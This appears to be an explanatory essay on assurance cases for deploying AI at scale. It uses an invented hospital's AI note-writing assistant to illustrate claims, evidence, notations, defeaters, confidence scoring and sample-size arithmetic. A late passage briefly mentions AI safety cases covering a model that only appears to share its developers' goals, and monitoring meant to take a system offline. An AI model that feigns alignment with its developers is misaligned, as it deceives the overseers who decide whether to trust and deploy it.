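# Assurance cases and evidence for safe and lawful deployment of AI systems at scale

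## What an organisation has to show, and to whom

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is acceptable safety. British nuclear operators have written safety cases since the 1960s. The offshore oil, rail and defence industries adopted the practice later, and developers and users of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to adopt it too. Before a system goes into wide use, people who did not build it have to decide whether to rely on it, and they need evidence beyond the builder's confidence.

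A fictional hospital group in England has bought an AI note-writing assistant. The assistant listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician corrects and approves before it enters the patient's record. The group piloted the assistant on 2,000 consultations in three clinics and now plans to use it across all its sites, for 4 million consultations a year. Real products like this, known as ambient scribes, are already on sale, and NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists ways they go wrong. A scribe may omit critical information or record a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis. Some accents and speech disorders make its transcripts less accurate, and clinicians may come to trust the drafts too much.

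### Claims, evidence and acceptable risk

If the supplier tells the group only that the note-writing assistant is safe, nobody can check the statement, because it doesn't specify the software version, who will use it, or how often it may fail. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the international standard for the field's vocabulary, defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that a defined property stays within stated limits, for a stated period and under stated conditions, with a stated allowance for uncertainty. For example, the supplier could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one approved note in 10,000 will contain a serious error over the next twelve months, if the group uses the current software version and trained clinicians in adult outpatient clinics review every draft. These numbers are invented, but at 4 million consultations a year, such a claim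 could be true even if almost 400 records contained a serious error, which nobody could tell from the word "safe".

Evidence is the data that bear on a claim, such as test results, inspections or audits of finished notes. The argument is the reasoning that explains why those data support the claim. If auditors find no serious error in the pilot's notes, someone still has to explain why the three pilot clinics resemble all the others. This reasoning can be set out in prose or in a diagram. ISO/IEC/IEEE require the finished case to have a sound argument, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises and every premise is true. One false premise, such as that clinicians read each draft before approving it, can invalidate a case even if its test results are excellent.

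The same standard defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) uses the word for the activity of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. The two senses are easy to confuse when a supplier reports that it has "done assurance", because it may have done all of these things and still lack grounds for confidence in the claim that matters to the buyer.

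A hazard is a condition of the system that could lead to harm. For example, a draft that leaves out a penicillin allergy is a hazard, but it leads to harm only if the clinician approves it and a colleague later prescribes from it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the safety engineers' definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity.

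The risk will not fall to zero while the assistant is in use, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable. ISO/IEC/IEEE define this only loosely, as the level that society's current values allow in a given context. British practice has a more workable test, which *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces to a 1949 court case over the death of a National Coal Board employee. An operator must keep reducing a risk until the money and effort needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Engineers call the result "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test applies to a middle band of risks. Above that band the operator may not run the system at all, and below it the risk is too small to need further work. For the hospital group, applying the test might mean asking whether a pharmacist's second look at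 every note that mentions a high-risk drug would be worth its cost.

Some people reject the test on ethical grounds because it treats certain preventable accidents as acceptable. Critics raised this objection when Britain decided not to install automatic train protection across its whole rail network, after British Rail estimated that the costs would far exceed the benefits.

All of this holds only within an operating context, meaning the users, sites, tasks, software version and oversight that the claim covers. If any of these changes, someone has to show that the claim still holds. The provider, which supplies the assistant, controls the software. The deployer, here the hospital group, controls most of the rest, including whether clinicians have time to read the drafts. NHS England follows this division, expecting the provider to document clinical safety under the DCB0129 standard and the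 deployer to write its own safety case under DCB0160.

### Safe but unlawful, lawful but unsafe

An organisation that calls an AI system safe is making a claim about a particular version, use and level of risk. If it also calls the system lawful, it is making a separate claim for each legal duty that applies to it, and evidence of safety may not support any of those claims.

If the assistant's notes are more accurate than the ones clinicians used to type, and clinicians catch its few errors, the deployment may be clinically safe. It is still unlawful if the group has not told patients that software is recording the conversation, or has never assessed the effect on their privacy. Under NHS England's 2026 guidance on data protection, explicit consent is not required where a scribe serves a patient's own care, but transparency is essential, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh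 guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026). The UK government guide also calls for a data protection impact assessment of any system that uses personal data.

Gaps of this sort may be common. BCS's *Overview of developments in AI guidance for primary care* includes a slide, summarising other people's research, which says that three in four digital tools influencing patient care in a typical NHS trust do not demonstrate compliance with minimum legal or clinical safety requirements. This figure counts missing evidence, and many of those tools may still work well.

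In the reverse case, the group has informed its patients and completed every assessment, but the assistant sometimes omits the word "no" when a patient has a strong accent, so "no chest pain" goes into the record as "chest pain". Patients are in danger even though every document is in order. Because hospitals also have a general duty to provide safe care, the danger would itself become a breach once the group knew about it, but somebody has to notice it first.

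On 2 September 2006 the Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met an exposed hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, describes it as a purely technical failure. The Nimrod already had a safety case, which had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000. In the official review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, Haddon-Cave concluded that the safety case "missed the key dangers". Those involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The safety case did not prevent the accident, though whether the Ministry of Defence had met all its legal duties is a separate matter.

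### From fixed rules to goals

Safety cases go back to a 1957 fire at Windscale, where a reactor that made plutonium burned for several hours. Parliament responded two years later with the first Nuclear Installations Act. Its 1965 successor requires every nuclear plant to have a licence, and *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) explains that the conditions of that licence include the duty to write a safety case. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, still requires licence holders to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to review it periodically.

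Most safety law of the time either prescribed fixed rules or set goals, and Wilkinson gives an example of each. The Power Press Regulations 1965 prescribed that after anyone had set a press's tools, nobody could use it until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device. The Factories Act 1961 set owners the goal of securely fencing every dangerous part of their machinery, and left them to work out which parts those were and how to fence them. Fixed rules can work very well, and many people credited the power press regulations, together with active inspectors, with a dramatic fall in accidents. But the rule-writers understood power presses. Where the technology is new or differs from site to site, an operator can comply with the letter of the rules and then stop thinking, a danger that Offshore Engineer points out for oil platforms.

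On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended safety cases for the whole offshore industry, and regulations followed in 1992. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes how they worked. The operator of each installation had to show that it had adequate systems for managing safety, and that it had reduced or would reduce the risks from major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable. After 30 November 1995, it was unlawful to operate an installation without a safety case that the Executive had accepted.

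Goal-setting of this kind still binds the operator to fixed rules. Wilkinson notes that once the regulator accepts a safety case, the operator's description of how it runs the plant becomes binding, and running it any other way is an offence. The operator writes these rules itself, for its own plant. *Argument-based assurance cases*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, recommends goals over one-size-fits-all standards for AI on similar grounds. For example, nobody drafting rules for medical software ten years ago could have specified the safeguards that a note-writing assistant needs.

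It is harder to establish how well the approach works. Wilkinson describes an operator that, while preparing its safety case, found long stretches of pressure-relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing this. In the Health and Safety Executive's evaluation, nine of 21 companies acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management, and most of the others credited Cullen's report. The Executive also saw evidence that risk had fallen substantially, though it was judging its own regime at an early stage. Managers complained about paperwork, and the industry's costs to the end of 1995 were between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion.

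Sujan and colleagues reviewed six industries and found no empirical evidence that regulation through safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries had adopted the method because it seemed sensible to make the reasoning explicit. Civil aviation has extremely low accident rates, yet makers of civil aircraft do not have to produce safety cases. The method also depends heavily on the people who review the cases. Paterson's *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* records calls after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 for the United States to adopt something like the British offshore regime. One American critic whom Sujan and colleagues cite argued against such a regime for the petrochemical industry because the American regulator lacked the resources to run it. For a buyer of AI, then, the existence of a safety case is weak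 evidence, and much depends on who has tried to find fault with it.

### Who asks for the evidence

Cullen thought that a safety case should satisfy the organisation that runs the system before it satisfies the regulator. In the hospital group, the first reader is therefore the executive who approves the rollout, whom safety engineers call the risk owner. Some risk remains after the group has done what it can about each hazard, and the executive must either accept it or pay to reduce it further. To decide, the executive needs a frank account of the remaining risk, including where the evidence is thin. A standard document produced by hired consultants is unlikely to provide that.

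A regulator decides whether the organisation may start or continue deployment. In Wilkinson's account of offshore regulation, inspectors judge whether the analysis is reasonable and the safeguards could work, then visit to check whether the safeguards are in use. They have found badly run installations with reassuring documents, and well-run ones whose documents made them look worse than they were. The note-writer could come under several regulators, and satisfying one would do little to satisfy the others. The medicines regulator is involved if the product counts as a medical device, the Care Quality Commission inspects the care that patients receive, and the ICO enforces data protection law.

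As a client, the hospital group also has to decide whether to buy, largely on evidence the seller has chosen. NHS England keeps a registry of self-certified suppliers, but it checks only that their submissions are complete and endorses none of them. The ICO suggests that a vendor offer its assurance case in advance, with a plain summary for lay readers and the full evidence for auditors, and limit access to commercially sensitive material to a few people. Individual clinicians have a similar but smaller decision to make. According to NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, they are professionally responsible for the information an AI scribe collects on their behalf, and should check that their organisation has approved the product.

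Patients and courts ask about a single case. A patient may want to know beforehand whether to object to the recording, or afterwards whether a wrong note led to a wrong treatment. A court must decide whether a particular party breached a duty to that patient. An error rate of one in 10,000 helps neither of them much. They need to know what the assistant drafted that day, which version of the assistant was used, and what the clinician changed. NHS England describes liability for AI as "complex and largely uncharted", and warns that a claim may fall on the hospital, which cannot delegate its duty of care to a supplier.

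### From three clinics to 4 million consultations

The pilot is weaker evidence for all these people than they may think. At 4 million consultations a year, the group will on average match the pilot's total about every four and a half hours. A serious error that affects one note in 10,000 would probably not have appeared in the pilot, but would occur some 400 times a year across the group. The three pilot clinics cannot have included every specialty, accent and badly placed microphone in the group. Clinicians in the pilot also knew that colleagues were watching the results, so they had good reason to read each draft carefully. After a year of routine use, some will approve drafts on trust at the end of a long clinic. The software will change too, and a new feature may even make the product a medical device in law. Legal duties apply before the rollout, since NHS England limits pilots to four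 months and does not exempt them from compliance, but routine use brings work that a short pilot barely tests. The group must keep auditing notes and collecting its own performance data, independently of the supplier's, for as long as it uses the assistant. The standard vocabulary is less help here, because the ISO/IEC/IEEE definitions do not cover the assurance of continuously operated services.

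## How an assurance case connects evidence to a claim

The hospital group has results from 2,000 pilot consultations and needs an argument that connects them to a claim about 4 million. The usual ways of writing down such an argument draw heavily on the work of the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in 1958 divided everyday arguments into six parts.

Suppose that during the pilot the group planted 200 serious errors in practice drafts, and clinicians caught 190 of them. (All figures for the hospital group are invented.) In Toulmin's terms, this result is the data, and the claim is that clinicians across the whole group will catch at least nine in ten serious errors. The warrant is the rule that connects the data to the claim, here the assumption that clinicians elsewhere check drafts about as well as those in the pilot. The backing is whatever supports the warrant, such as records showing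 that everyone took the same training. A qualifier such as "probably" marks how strong the conclusion is. The rebuttal is a circumstance in which the claim would fail even though the data are correct. For example, clinicians may check less once they trust the assistant.

A sceptic can accept all 190 catches and still reject the claim, because the warrant is the weak point. People often leave warrants unwritten because they seem obvious, so nobody examines them.

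### Two notations

In the early 1990s researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), partly because they had found Toulmin's scheme awkward for safety arguments. A rectangle at the top of a GSN diagram holds the main claim, which GSN calls a goal. A parallelogram beneath it holds the strategy, which is how the author has split the goal into smaller ones, such as "consider each hazard in turn". Circles at the bottom hold solutions, which are references to evidence such as an audit report. Rounded boxes at the side give context, such as the software version, and ovals hold assumptions and justifications. Solid-headed arrows lead from a goal to its support and hollow-headed ones to its context, while a diamond under a goal marks it as unfinished. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 figure that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

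Some authors add a small black square to a link that needs its own argument. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) puts one beside the list of hazards, because everything below the list depends on it being complete.

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the London consultancy Adelard, has only the three elements in its name. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define an argument as a rule that links what people know or assume to the claim they are investigating. This is very close to Toulmin's warrant. In GSN the justification for a step is optional. A CAE diagram has a place for it at every step, but authors sometimes leave it out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published CAE case for a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability) in which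 evidence is placed directly under the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. Readers have to work out for themselves why that claim follows from the test results.

### A case for the note-writing assistant

The hospital group's top claim is that fewer than one in 10,000 approved notes will contain a serious error over the next twelve months. Its supplier could have made the same claim. The group keeps the claim's conditions on software, clinics and review, along with its 95% confidence, and splits the claim into four sub-claims.

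| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **Hazards.** The group has found every way in which a draft is likely to cause serious harm, and has a safeguard against each. | A hazard log from workshops with clinicians; the supplier's own hazard log; incident reports from the pilot |
| **Error rate.** Fewer than one draft in 1,000 contains a serious error. | Auditors compared 10,000 drafts, from the pilot and from acted consultations, with the recordings and found three serious errors |
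| **Checking.** Clinicians catch at least nine in ten serious errors before they approve a note. | Clinicians caught 190 of 200 planted errors; records of their edits during the pilot |
| **Change.** No new version or feature reaches clinicians until the group has repeated these tests. | The contract with the supplier; release records; the results of one rehearsed update |

The top claim follows from these sub-claims mostly by arithmetic. If fewer than one draft in 1,000 has a serious error, and clinicians miss at most one such error in ten, then fewer than one approved note in 10,000 has one. Across 4 million consultations, that means fewer than 4,000 drafts and fewer than 400 approved notes with serious errors. The hazard sub-claim defines which errors the auditors count as serious. The sub-claim about change supports applying the test results to the full year. Both samples are large enough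 to support their figures with 95% confidence, but only if they resemble routine use.

The numerical targets in the sub-claims should be based on the hazards. Habli and colleagues show how this works for a satellite that detects wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, so the designers require the system to identify 95% of the active fires that its instrument captures in the area of interest. Another is that fire crews go to a fire that doesn't exist, so the designers allow no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month.

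### Attacking the case

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the reasoning that connects them, and it must be specific enough to investigate. For example, "the auditors missed some omissions" counts because a second auditor can check whether they did, while "AI is unreliable" is too vague to investigate.

The most serious defeater for the hospital group is that clinicians will check less as their trust grows. The planted-error test measures only how well they checked during the pilot. If they catch only half of the serious errors a year later, one approved note in 2,000 could contain such an error. That would be up to 2,000 records a year, five times the number in the top claim. The pilot result would still be correct, but it would be weak evidence about routine use.

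The group could respond by repeating the planted-error test every month, though clinicians may learn to recognise a practice draft. It could also change the system so that a clinician has to confirm every drug, dose and allergy separately before approving a note. This takes time in a busy clinic, and people can learn to click through confirmations without reading them, which is a new defeater. Or the group could narrow the claim so that it covers three months instead of twelve and lapses unless clinicians are still catching nine errors in ten. This claim is the easiest to defend, but the executive would be approving less than the project team asked for.

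A defeater can also concern the evidence itself. Auditors may overlook omissions, because missing information in a note is harder to notice than incorrect information. If a second auditor found just two more serious errors among the 10,000 drafts, the sample would no longer support a serious error rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

The sub-claim about change could be false without anyone at the hospital knowing. Many AI products depend on a language model that another company maintains, and Lee and colleagues point out that this company may update it without notice. The hospital's contract binds the supplier but not the company that maintains the model. The supplier might be able to secure a fixed version of the model. If it can't, the group could run the same 500 recorded consultations through the assistant every night and suspend it if the drafts change. The group would then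 have to weaken the sub-claim from "no untested change reaches clinicians" to "no untested change goes unnoticed for more than a day".

Some defeaters fail. For example, a reviewer may suspect that the assistant makes more errors in noisy rooms, and a further sample may show that it doesn't. The group should keep both the suspicion and the answer in the case, or the next reviewer will have to investigate the same suspicion again.

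### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two computer scientists, have built this kind of attack into a method they call Assurance 2.0. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) explains that the author has to justify every step of the argument and list the conditions on which the justification depends in a "sideclaim". In the hospital's case, the step from the audit to the error rate would need a sideclaim that the audited consultations resemble those in the other clinics. The whole argument may depend on that condition, and an author who uses a simpler notation can easily leave it out.

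The author also presents each piece of evidence as two claims, first what somebody measured and then what the measurement means. For instance, the first claim might be that auditors found three serious errors in 10,000 drafts, and the second that fewer than one draft in 1,000 contains a serious error. People seldom argue about the measurement, so reviewers should spend their time on the second claim.

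Evidence is useful only if it would probably have looked different had the claim been false. Bloomfield and Rushby measure this by dividing the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false, then taking the logarithm of that ratio. Suppose the group surveys its clinicians and 90% say they like the assistant. They might well like it just as much if it omitted allergies, in which case the ratio is close to one, its logarithm is near zero, and the survey adds almost nothing to the safety case. In an example with made-up numbers, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that faulty software would pass its tests 33% of the time. If the engineers first make sure that the specification is testable, this falls to 13%, and a pass becomes much better evidence.

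Reviewers then look for defeaters. They may also write a counter-case, which is a full argument, with evidence, for the opposite conclusion. A reviewer who has to show that more than one approved note in 10,000 will contain a serious error has a reason to seek out the clinic with the worst microphones. The aim is an "indefeasible" argument, meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict. This standard is very hard to meet for software that changes every few months, and in practice some doubts remain.

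Bloomfield and Rushby sort these residual doubts by risk. A significant doubt exceeds the acceptable threshold on its own, so the author must treat it as a defeater and resolve it. A minor doubt falls below the threshold, but many together could exceed it, so somebody has to count them. Minor doubts are manageable if their total risk is low enough. Negligible doubts stay below the threshold however many there are. For the hospital group, a misspelt street name is negligible, a wrong date for a routine follow-up is minor, and the possibility that a note enters the wrong patient's record is significant.

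### What AI adds to the argument

The case so far would suit many kinds of medical software. Habli and colleagues at the University of York propose a larger structure for AI, the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. It links separate arguments about the ethics of a deployment, the whole system in its setting, any AI model trained for one purpose, and any underlying general-purpose model. The supplier would write most of the argument about the models, and the hospital group would write most of the argument about the clinics.

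The group's top claim could be true even if the risk fell unfairly on some patients. Suppose that 2% of patients have accents that the assistant handles badly, and one in 500 of their approved notes contains a serious error, against one in 20,000 for everybody else. The group would then file about 356 bad records a year, which is few enough to satisfy the claim, but 160 of them would belong to that 2% of patients. Habli and colleagues want the ethical argument to show explicitly that benefits and risks are distributed fairly, and that no group bears the risk while others enjoy the benefit. They also ask for an argument about safety outside the operating context. The hospital's claim covers adult outpatient clinics and doesn't address what happens if a doctor opens the assistant in a children's ward. The group might deal with this by having the software block such use.

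Lee and colleagues sort claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven, and combine them into templates for recurring problems, such as a model that keeps changing or a task with no agreed right answer. The hospital faces the second problem too, because two good clinicians may disagree about what belongs in a note. Following the template, the group would argue that the assistant's notes are no worse than the ones clinicians used to type. The strength of that argument depends on the quality of the typed notes, which nobody ever certified.

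Templates help inexperienced authors avoid leaving things out, but they can also let authors complete a safety case without thinking. Feakins and colleagues object to an earlier proposal to turn AI safety cases into hard standards, because people adopted safety cases to get away from fixed rules.

### Putting a number on confidence

Suppose the hospital's assessors are 95% sure of each of the four sub-claims. The argument works only if all four are true. If they are independent, the probability of that is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. But they may well not be independent, because an overworked clinic will check drafts less carefully and also report fewer incidents. The assessors can instead add up each sub-claim's 5% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 20%, so the chance that all four are true is at least 80%, whether or not they are independent. To guarantee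 the 95% that the group wants, the assessors would have to be 98.75% sure of each sub-claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby used both calculations in earlier work but no longer recommend them for general use. In a large case, each layer of argument lowers the result, so confidence in the top claim always comes out very low. They now ask the assessor to decide first how the sub-claims are related. This decision greatly affects the result, even when confidence in all four sub-claims is 95%.

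| How the four sub-claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the top claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true; dependence unknown | 1 − (4 × 0.05) | At least 80% |
| All must be true; independent | 0.95⁴ | 81% |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the possible problems | Average of the four | 95% |
| Each independently rules out the same problems | 1 − 0.05⁴ | 99.999% |

The hospital's case belongs in the first two rows because its arithmetic no longer holds if any sub-claim fails. An assessor who mistook it for the kind in the last row would report near-certainty from the same evidence.

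*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to score an argument that an AI system cannot help much with cyberattacks. The argument included a claim that the developer would take a dangerous function out of service within a week. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the assessors were 48% confident that monitoring would detect every new kind of attack within a day, 81% confident that staff would then revise the safety case within five days, and 56% confident that the system would go offline a day after the top claim became false. Each stage depends on the one before, so the three figures can be multiplied, which gives about 22%. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to assign such numbers, but found that the effort could improve the case. The numbers at least show which stage needs the most work.

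Confidence scores can also mislead badly. In a NASA study, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 published techniques. They altered the inventors' own examples to see whether the techniques would give absurd results, and nine of the 12 did. The other three had no worked example that the researchers could reproduce or usefully alter.

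In one of Graydon and Holloway's examples, a system had 21 hazards, and the evidence showed that engineers had almost certainly failed to eliminate one of them. The score for overall safety fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, still high enough to accept the argument under that technique. When they relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, the score dropped to 0.08, although the system and the evidence had not changed. With another technique, they cut confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, but confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%. A third technique relied on a questionnaire about the people who compiled the hazard log. The log could get a very high score even if it was compiled by two engineers well known to be incompetent, provided that they worked independently and had signed the attendance sheet.

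Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate a score only after reviewers have judged every step of the argument sound. Reviewers would therefore reject a hazard list in which they had 0.1% confidence, and no score would be calculated. This review handles extreme cases but helps less when a sub-claim is merely doubtful. For example, two sub-claims held at 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. Dividing the stronger one into ten smaller sub-claims and assigning 95% to each raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because each smaller sub-claim would have less evidence and deserve less confidence. An honest assessor would lower those figures, but the formula does not prevent a team that needs to reach a threshold from keeping them at 95%.

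There are still good reasons to want numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, planners interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. They also recall the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about how seals would behave in the cold.

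The most useful number for the hospital's executive may be the expected risk, allowing for the chance that the case is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate it by multiplying the risk if the case is right by the confidence in the case, multiplying the risk if the case is wrong by the doubt, and adding the two. Suppose the error rate is one in 10,000 if the group's case is right and one in 1,000 if it is wrong, and the executive is 80% confident in the case. The expected rate is then 2.8 in 10,000, or about 1,120 bad records a year instead of 400. Most of that risk comes from the 20% chance that the case is wrong, so the group would gain more by testing its weakest sub-claim than by asking the supplier for a slightly better model.

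### Paperwork, bias and timing

In his official review of the Nimrod accident, Haddon-Cave described the aircraft's safety case as a paperwork exercise. He warned that the top goal of a GSN diagram can lead its authors to a conclusion they have already assumed, making the case a self-fulfilling prophecy. He said this leaves them overconfident when they should be listing what they don't know. He also complained that consultants produced charts several yards long that became an end in themselves.

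Habli and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that a safety case is a way of thinking about safety and that the document only records it. They think the method turns into bureaucracy when people adopt it without that mindset. This is reasonable but hard to test, since anyone can blame a failure afterwards on a missing mindset. It is more practical to check what the case has changed. If the hospital group's reviewers raised 30 defeaters and none led to a change in the claim or the system, the executive should be suspicious.

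Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that asking people to show that a system is safe leads to confirmation bias, because they tend to notice the evidence that agrees with them. She would rather ask engineers to show how the system could be unsafe. Defeaters and counter-cases are ways to attempt this within an assurance case. One scoring technique that Graydon and Holloway reviewed has a similar purpose, and analysts who use it rate both how sufficient and how insufficient each piece of evidence is. Its inventors report less bias in their preliminary experience, which is much weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. People who choose the defeaters for their own case may choose easy ones, so it is better if somebody else chooses them.

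Ryan Greenblatt makes a related objection to safety cases for powerful AI in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025). He expects that a company that failed to make a good safety case would very likely carry on anyway, and that its researchers would feel pressure to make the company look good. He proposes that AI companies instead publish risk reports that collect the evidence for and against serious risk, including incidents, broken commitments, employees' views, and risks that nobody has enough evidence to rule out. Outside experts with no financial stake would review these reports.

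Greenblatt himself raises the obvious counterargument, which is about the burden of proof. A developer that must show its system is safe, and can't, has a reason to stop. A risk report might conclude only that there is no compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission to go ahead. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should fall on developers, but he expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce bad ones, and he doubts that a missing or poor safety case would provoke strong action. He would let companies include a safety case in the risk report, where outsiders could criticise it. One reader commented under his essay that renaming the document would hardly make its writers more candid.

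Feakins and colleagues respond that Greenblatt's complaint applies more to the cases AI researchers have been writing than to established practice, in which engineers collect evidence about risks throughout development. That is only a partial defence, because the Nimrod's safety case came out of established practice. Greenblatt's objection is strongest where nobody can stop the developer. A safety case is more useful to someone who can refuse the rollout, as the hospital's executive can.

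Feakins and colleagues object that many people start writing an AI safety case only when the model is finished, and then argue that it is safe to release because tests have not revealed dangerous behaviour. In aerospace, they point out, a system is safe to deploy because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one of many steps. Their sample safety case covers two hazards: a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, and one that only appears to share its developers' goals. For each, they call for evidence from development, deployment and the period after release.

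Some evidence about an AI system cannot be gathered early. Lee and colleagues stress that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, so no safety case written beforehand could cover them. This is a reason to keep revising a case, but it doesn't justify starting late. The hospital group buys a finished product and cannot influence how the model was trained, but it does choose the supplier, the design of the approval screen and the length of each appointment. If it had begun its case before signing the contract, it might have discovered the outside company's model while it could still negotiate over updates.

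### Whether assurance cases work

There is very little evidence that assurance cases make systems safer. Sujan and colleagues found none, and Habli and colleagues, who advocate the method, concede that nobody has conclusively shown that it works.

Research on how well people judge these arguments is also thin. Graydon and Holloway found one experiment and one survey behind the 12 scoring techniques. In the experiment, 31 master's students rated arguments on a five-point scale. When the same student rated the same argument twice, the ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the kind of argument. Scores from the technique being tested differed from the students' ratings by about as much. The researchers had used the students' answers both to tune the technique and to test it, which probably made it look more accurate. In the survey, 21 safety experts watched a presentation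 of another technique, and 13 agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, although nobody had measured its accuracy. Neither study compared reviewers who had an assurance case with reviewers who had the same evidence without one.

That comparison would not be hard to run. A researcher could plant flaws in a body of evidence, give one panel the evidence alone and another the evidence with a structured argument, and count the flaws each panel found. Graydon and Holloway also suggest checking whether high confidence goes with fewer accidents, but accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety cases confidential. The hospital group is better placed than most to try this check. If its top claim is true, an audit of 100,000 approved notes should find about ten serious errors at most. If the auditors find 50, the group will know that its argument was wrong.

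## How much testing supports a claim about millions of uses

Suppose auditors compare all 2,000 approved notes from the hospital group's pilot with the recordings and find no serious errors. This result does not establish the group's claim that fewer than one approved note in 10,000 will contain a serious error, because at the usual 95% confidence it cannot rule out a rate nearly 15 times as high.

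### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that an approved note contains a serious error. Assume for now that p is the same for every note, that an error in one note does not make an error in another more likely, and that the auditors miss nothing. The chance that a single note is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n notes are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ.

A system with failure rate p has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of completing n independent trials without a failure. This probability falls as p rises, and statisticians conventionally reject any p that makes it less than 5%. The largest p not rejected satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This 95% upper bound on the failure rate is called the rule of three.

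For 2,000 clean notes the bound is 3 in 2,000, or 6,000 serious errors a year in 4 million consultations. The true number may be far lower, but the pilot can't show that. The group would need 30,000 clean notes to support its claim of one in 10,000. A claim of one in 100,000 would need 300,000 clean notes and would still allow 40 serious errors a year.

The 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 if the audit finds one error and 6.3 if it finds two, so a group that expects to find one error should plan to audit about 47,000 notes instead of 30,000. The group also has to fix this number in advance, because auditors who keep extending a sample until the result looks good will pass bad systems more than 5% of the time.

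A good system can also fail such a test. If the assistant's true rate of serious errors is one in a million notes, a tenth of the claimed maximum of one in 100,000, a test of 300,000 notes still has a 26% chance of including at least one serious error.

The group's assurance case needed much less testing because it multiplied the error rate in drafts by the share of errors that clinicians miss. This calculation works only if clinicians catch the assistant's own errors as often as they catch planted ones.

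### Clustered notes and missed errors

Errors tend to cluster by clinician, since one doctor may sit too far from the microphone and another may approve drafts without reading them. Suppose 20 clinicians each contributed 100 notes to the pilot, and the correlation between errors in any two notes by the same clinician is 0.05. A correlation of 0 would mean the errors are independent, and 1 would mean each clinician's notes are either all good or all bad.

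Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of notes per clinician and ρ is the correlation. Here the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95, so the 2,000 notes provide about as much information as 336 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 6,000 serious errors a year to about 36,000. Spreading the 2,000 notes across more clinicians would lower the bound far more than collecting extra notes from the original 20.

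| Clinicians and notes | Equivalent independent notes | Upper bound on serious errors a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 clinicians, 100 notes each | 336 | 36,000 |
| 20 clinicians, 10,000 notes each | 399 | 30,000 |
| 200 clinicians, 10 notes each | 1,379 | 8,700 |
| 2,000 clinicians, one note each | 2,000 | 6,000 |

The correction is rough, and the group can't estimate the correlation from a pilot with no errors. It would have to use the correlation for more common mistakes, such as misspelt drug names. For errors this rare, a correlation of 0.05 is also fairly pessimistic, since it implies that a few clinicians account for most of them. But notes from the same clinic may also resemble each other, and the pilot had only three clinics.

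Auditors also miss some errors. If they catch only 80% of serious errors, a true rate of one in 100,000 looks to them like one in 125,000. To support the original claim, they need 300,000 ÷ 0.8, or 375,000, notes that appear clean. The group could measure the 80% by planting errors in the notes that auditors read. The larger sample makes up for missed errors if auditors miss them more or less at random. If they can never detect a certain kind of error, for instance because the microphone didn't pick up what the patient said, a larger sample won't reveal it.

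### Hundreds of millions of miles

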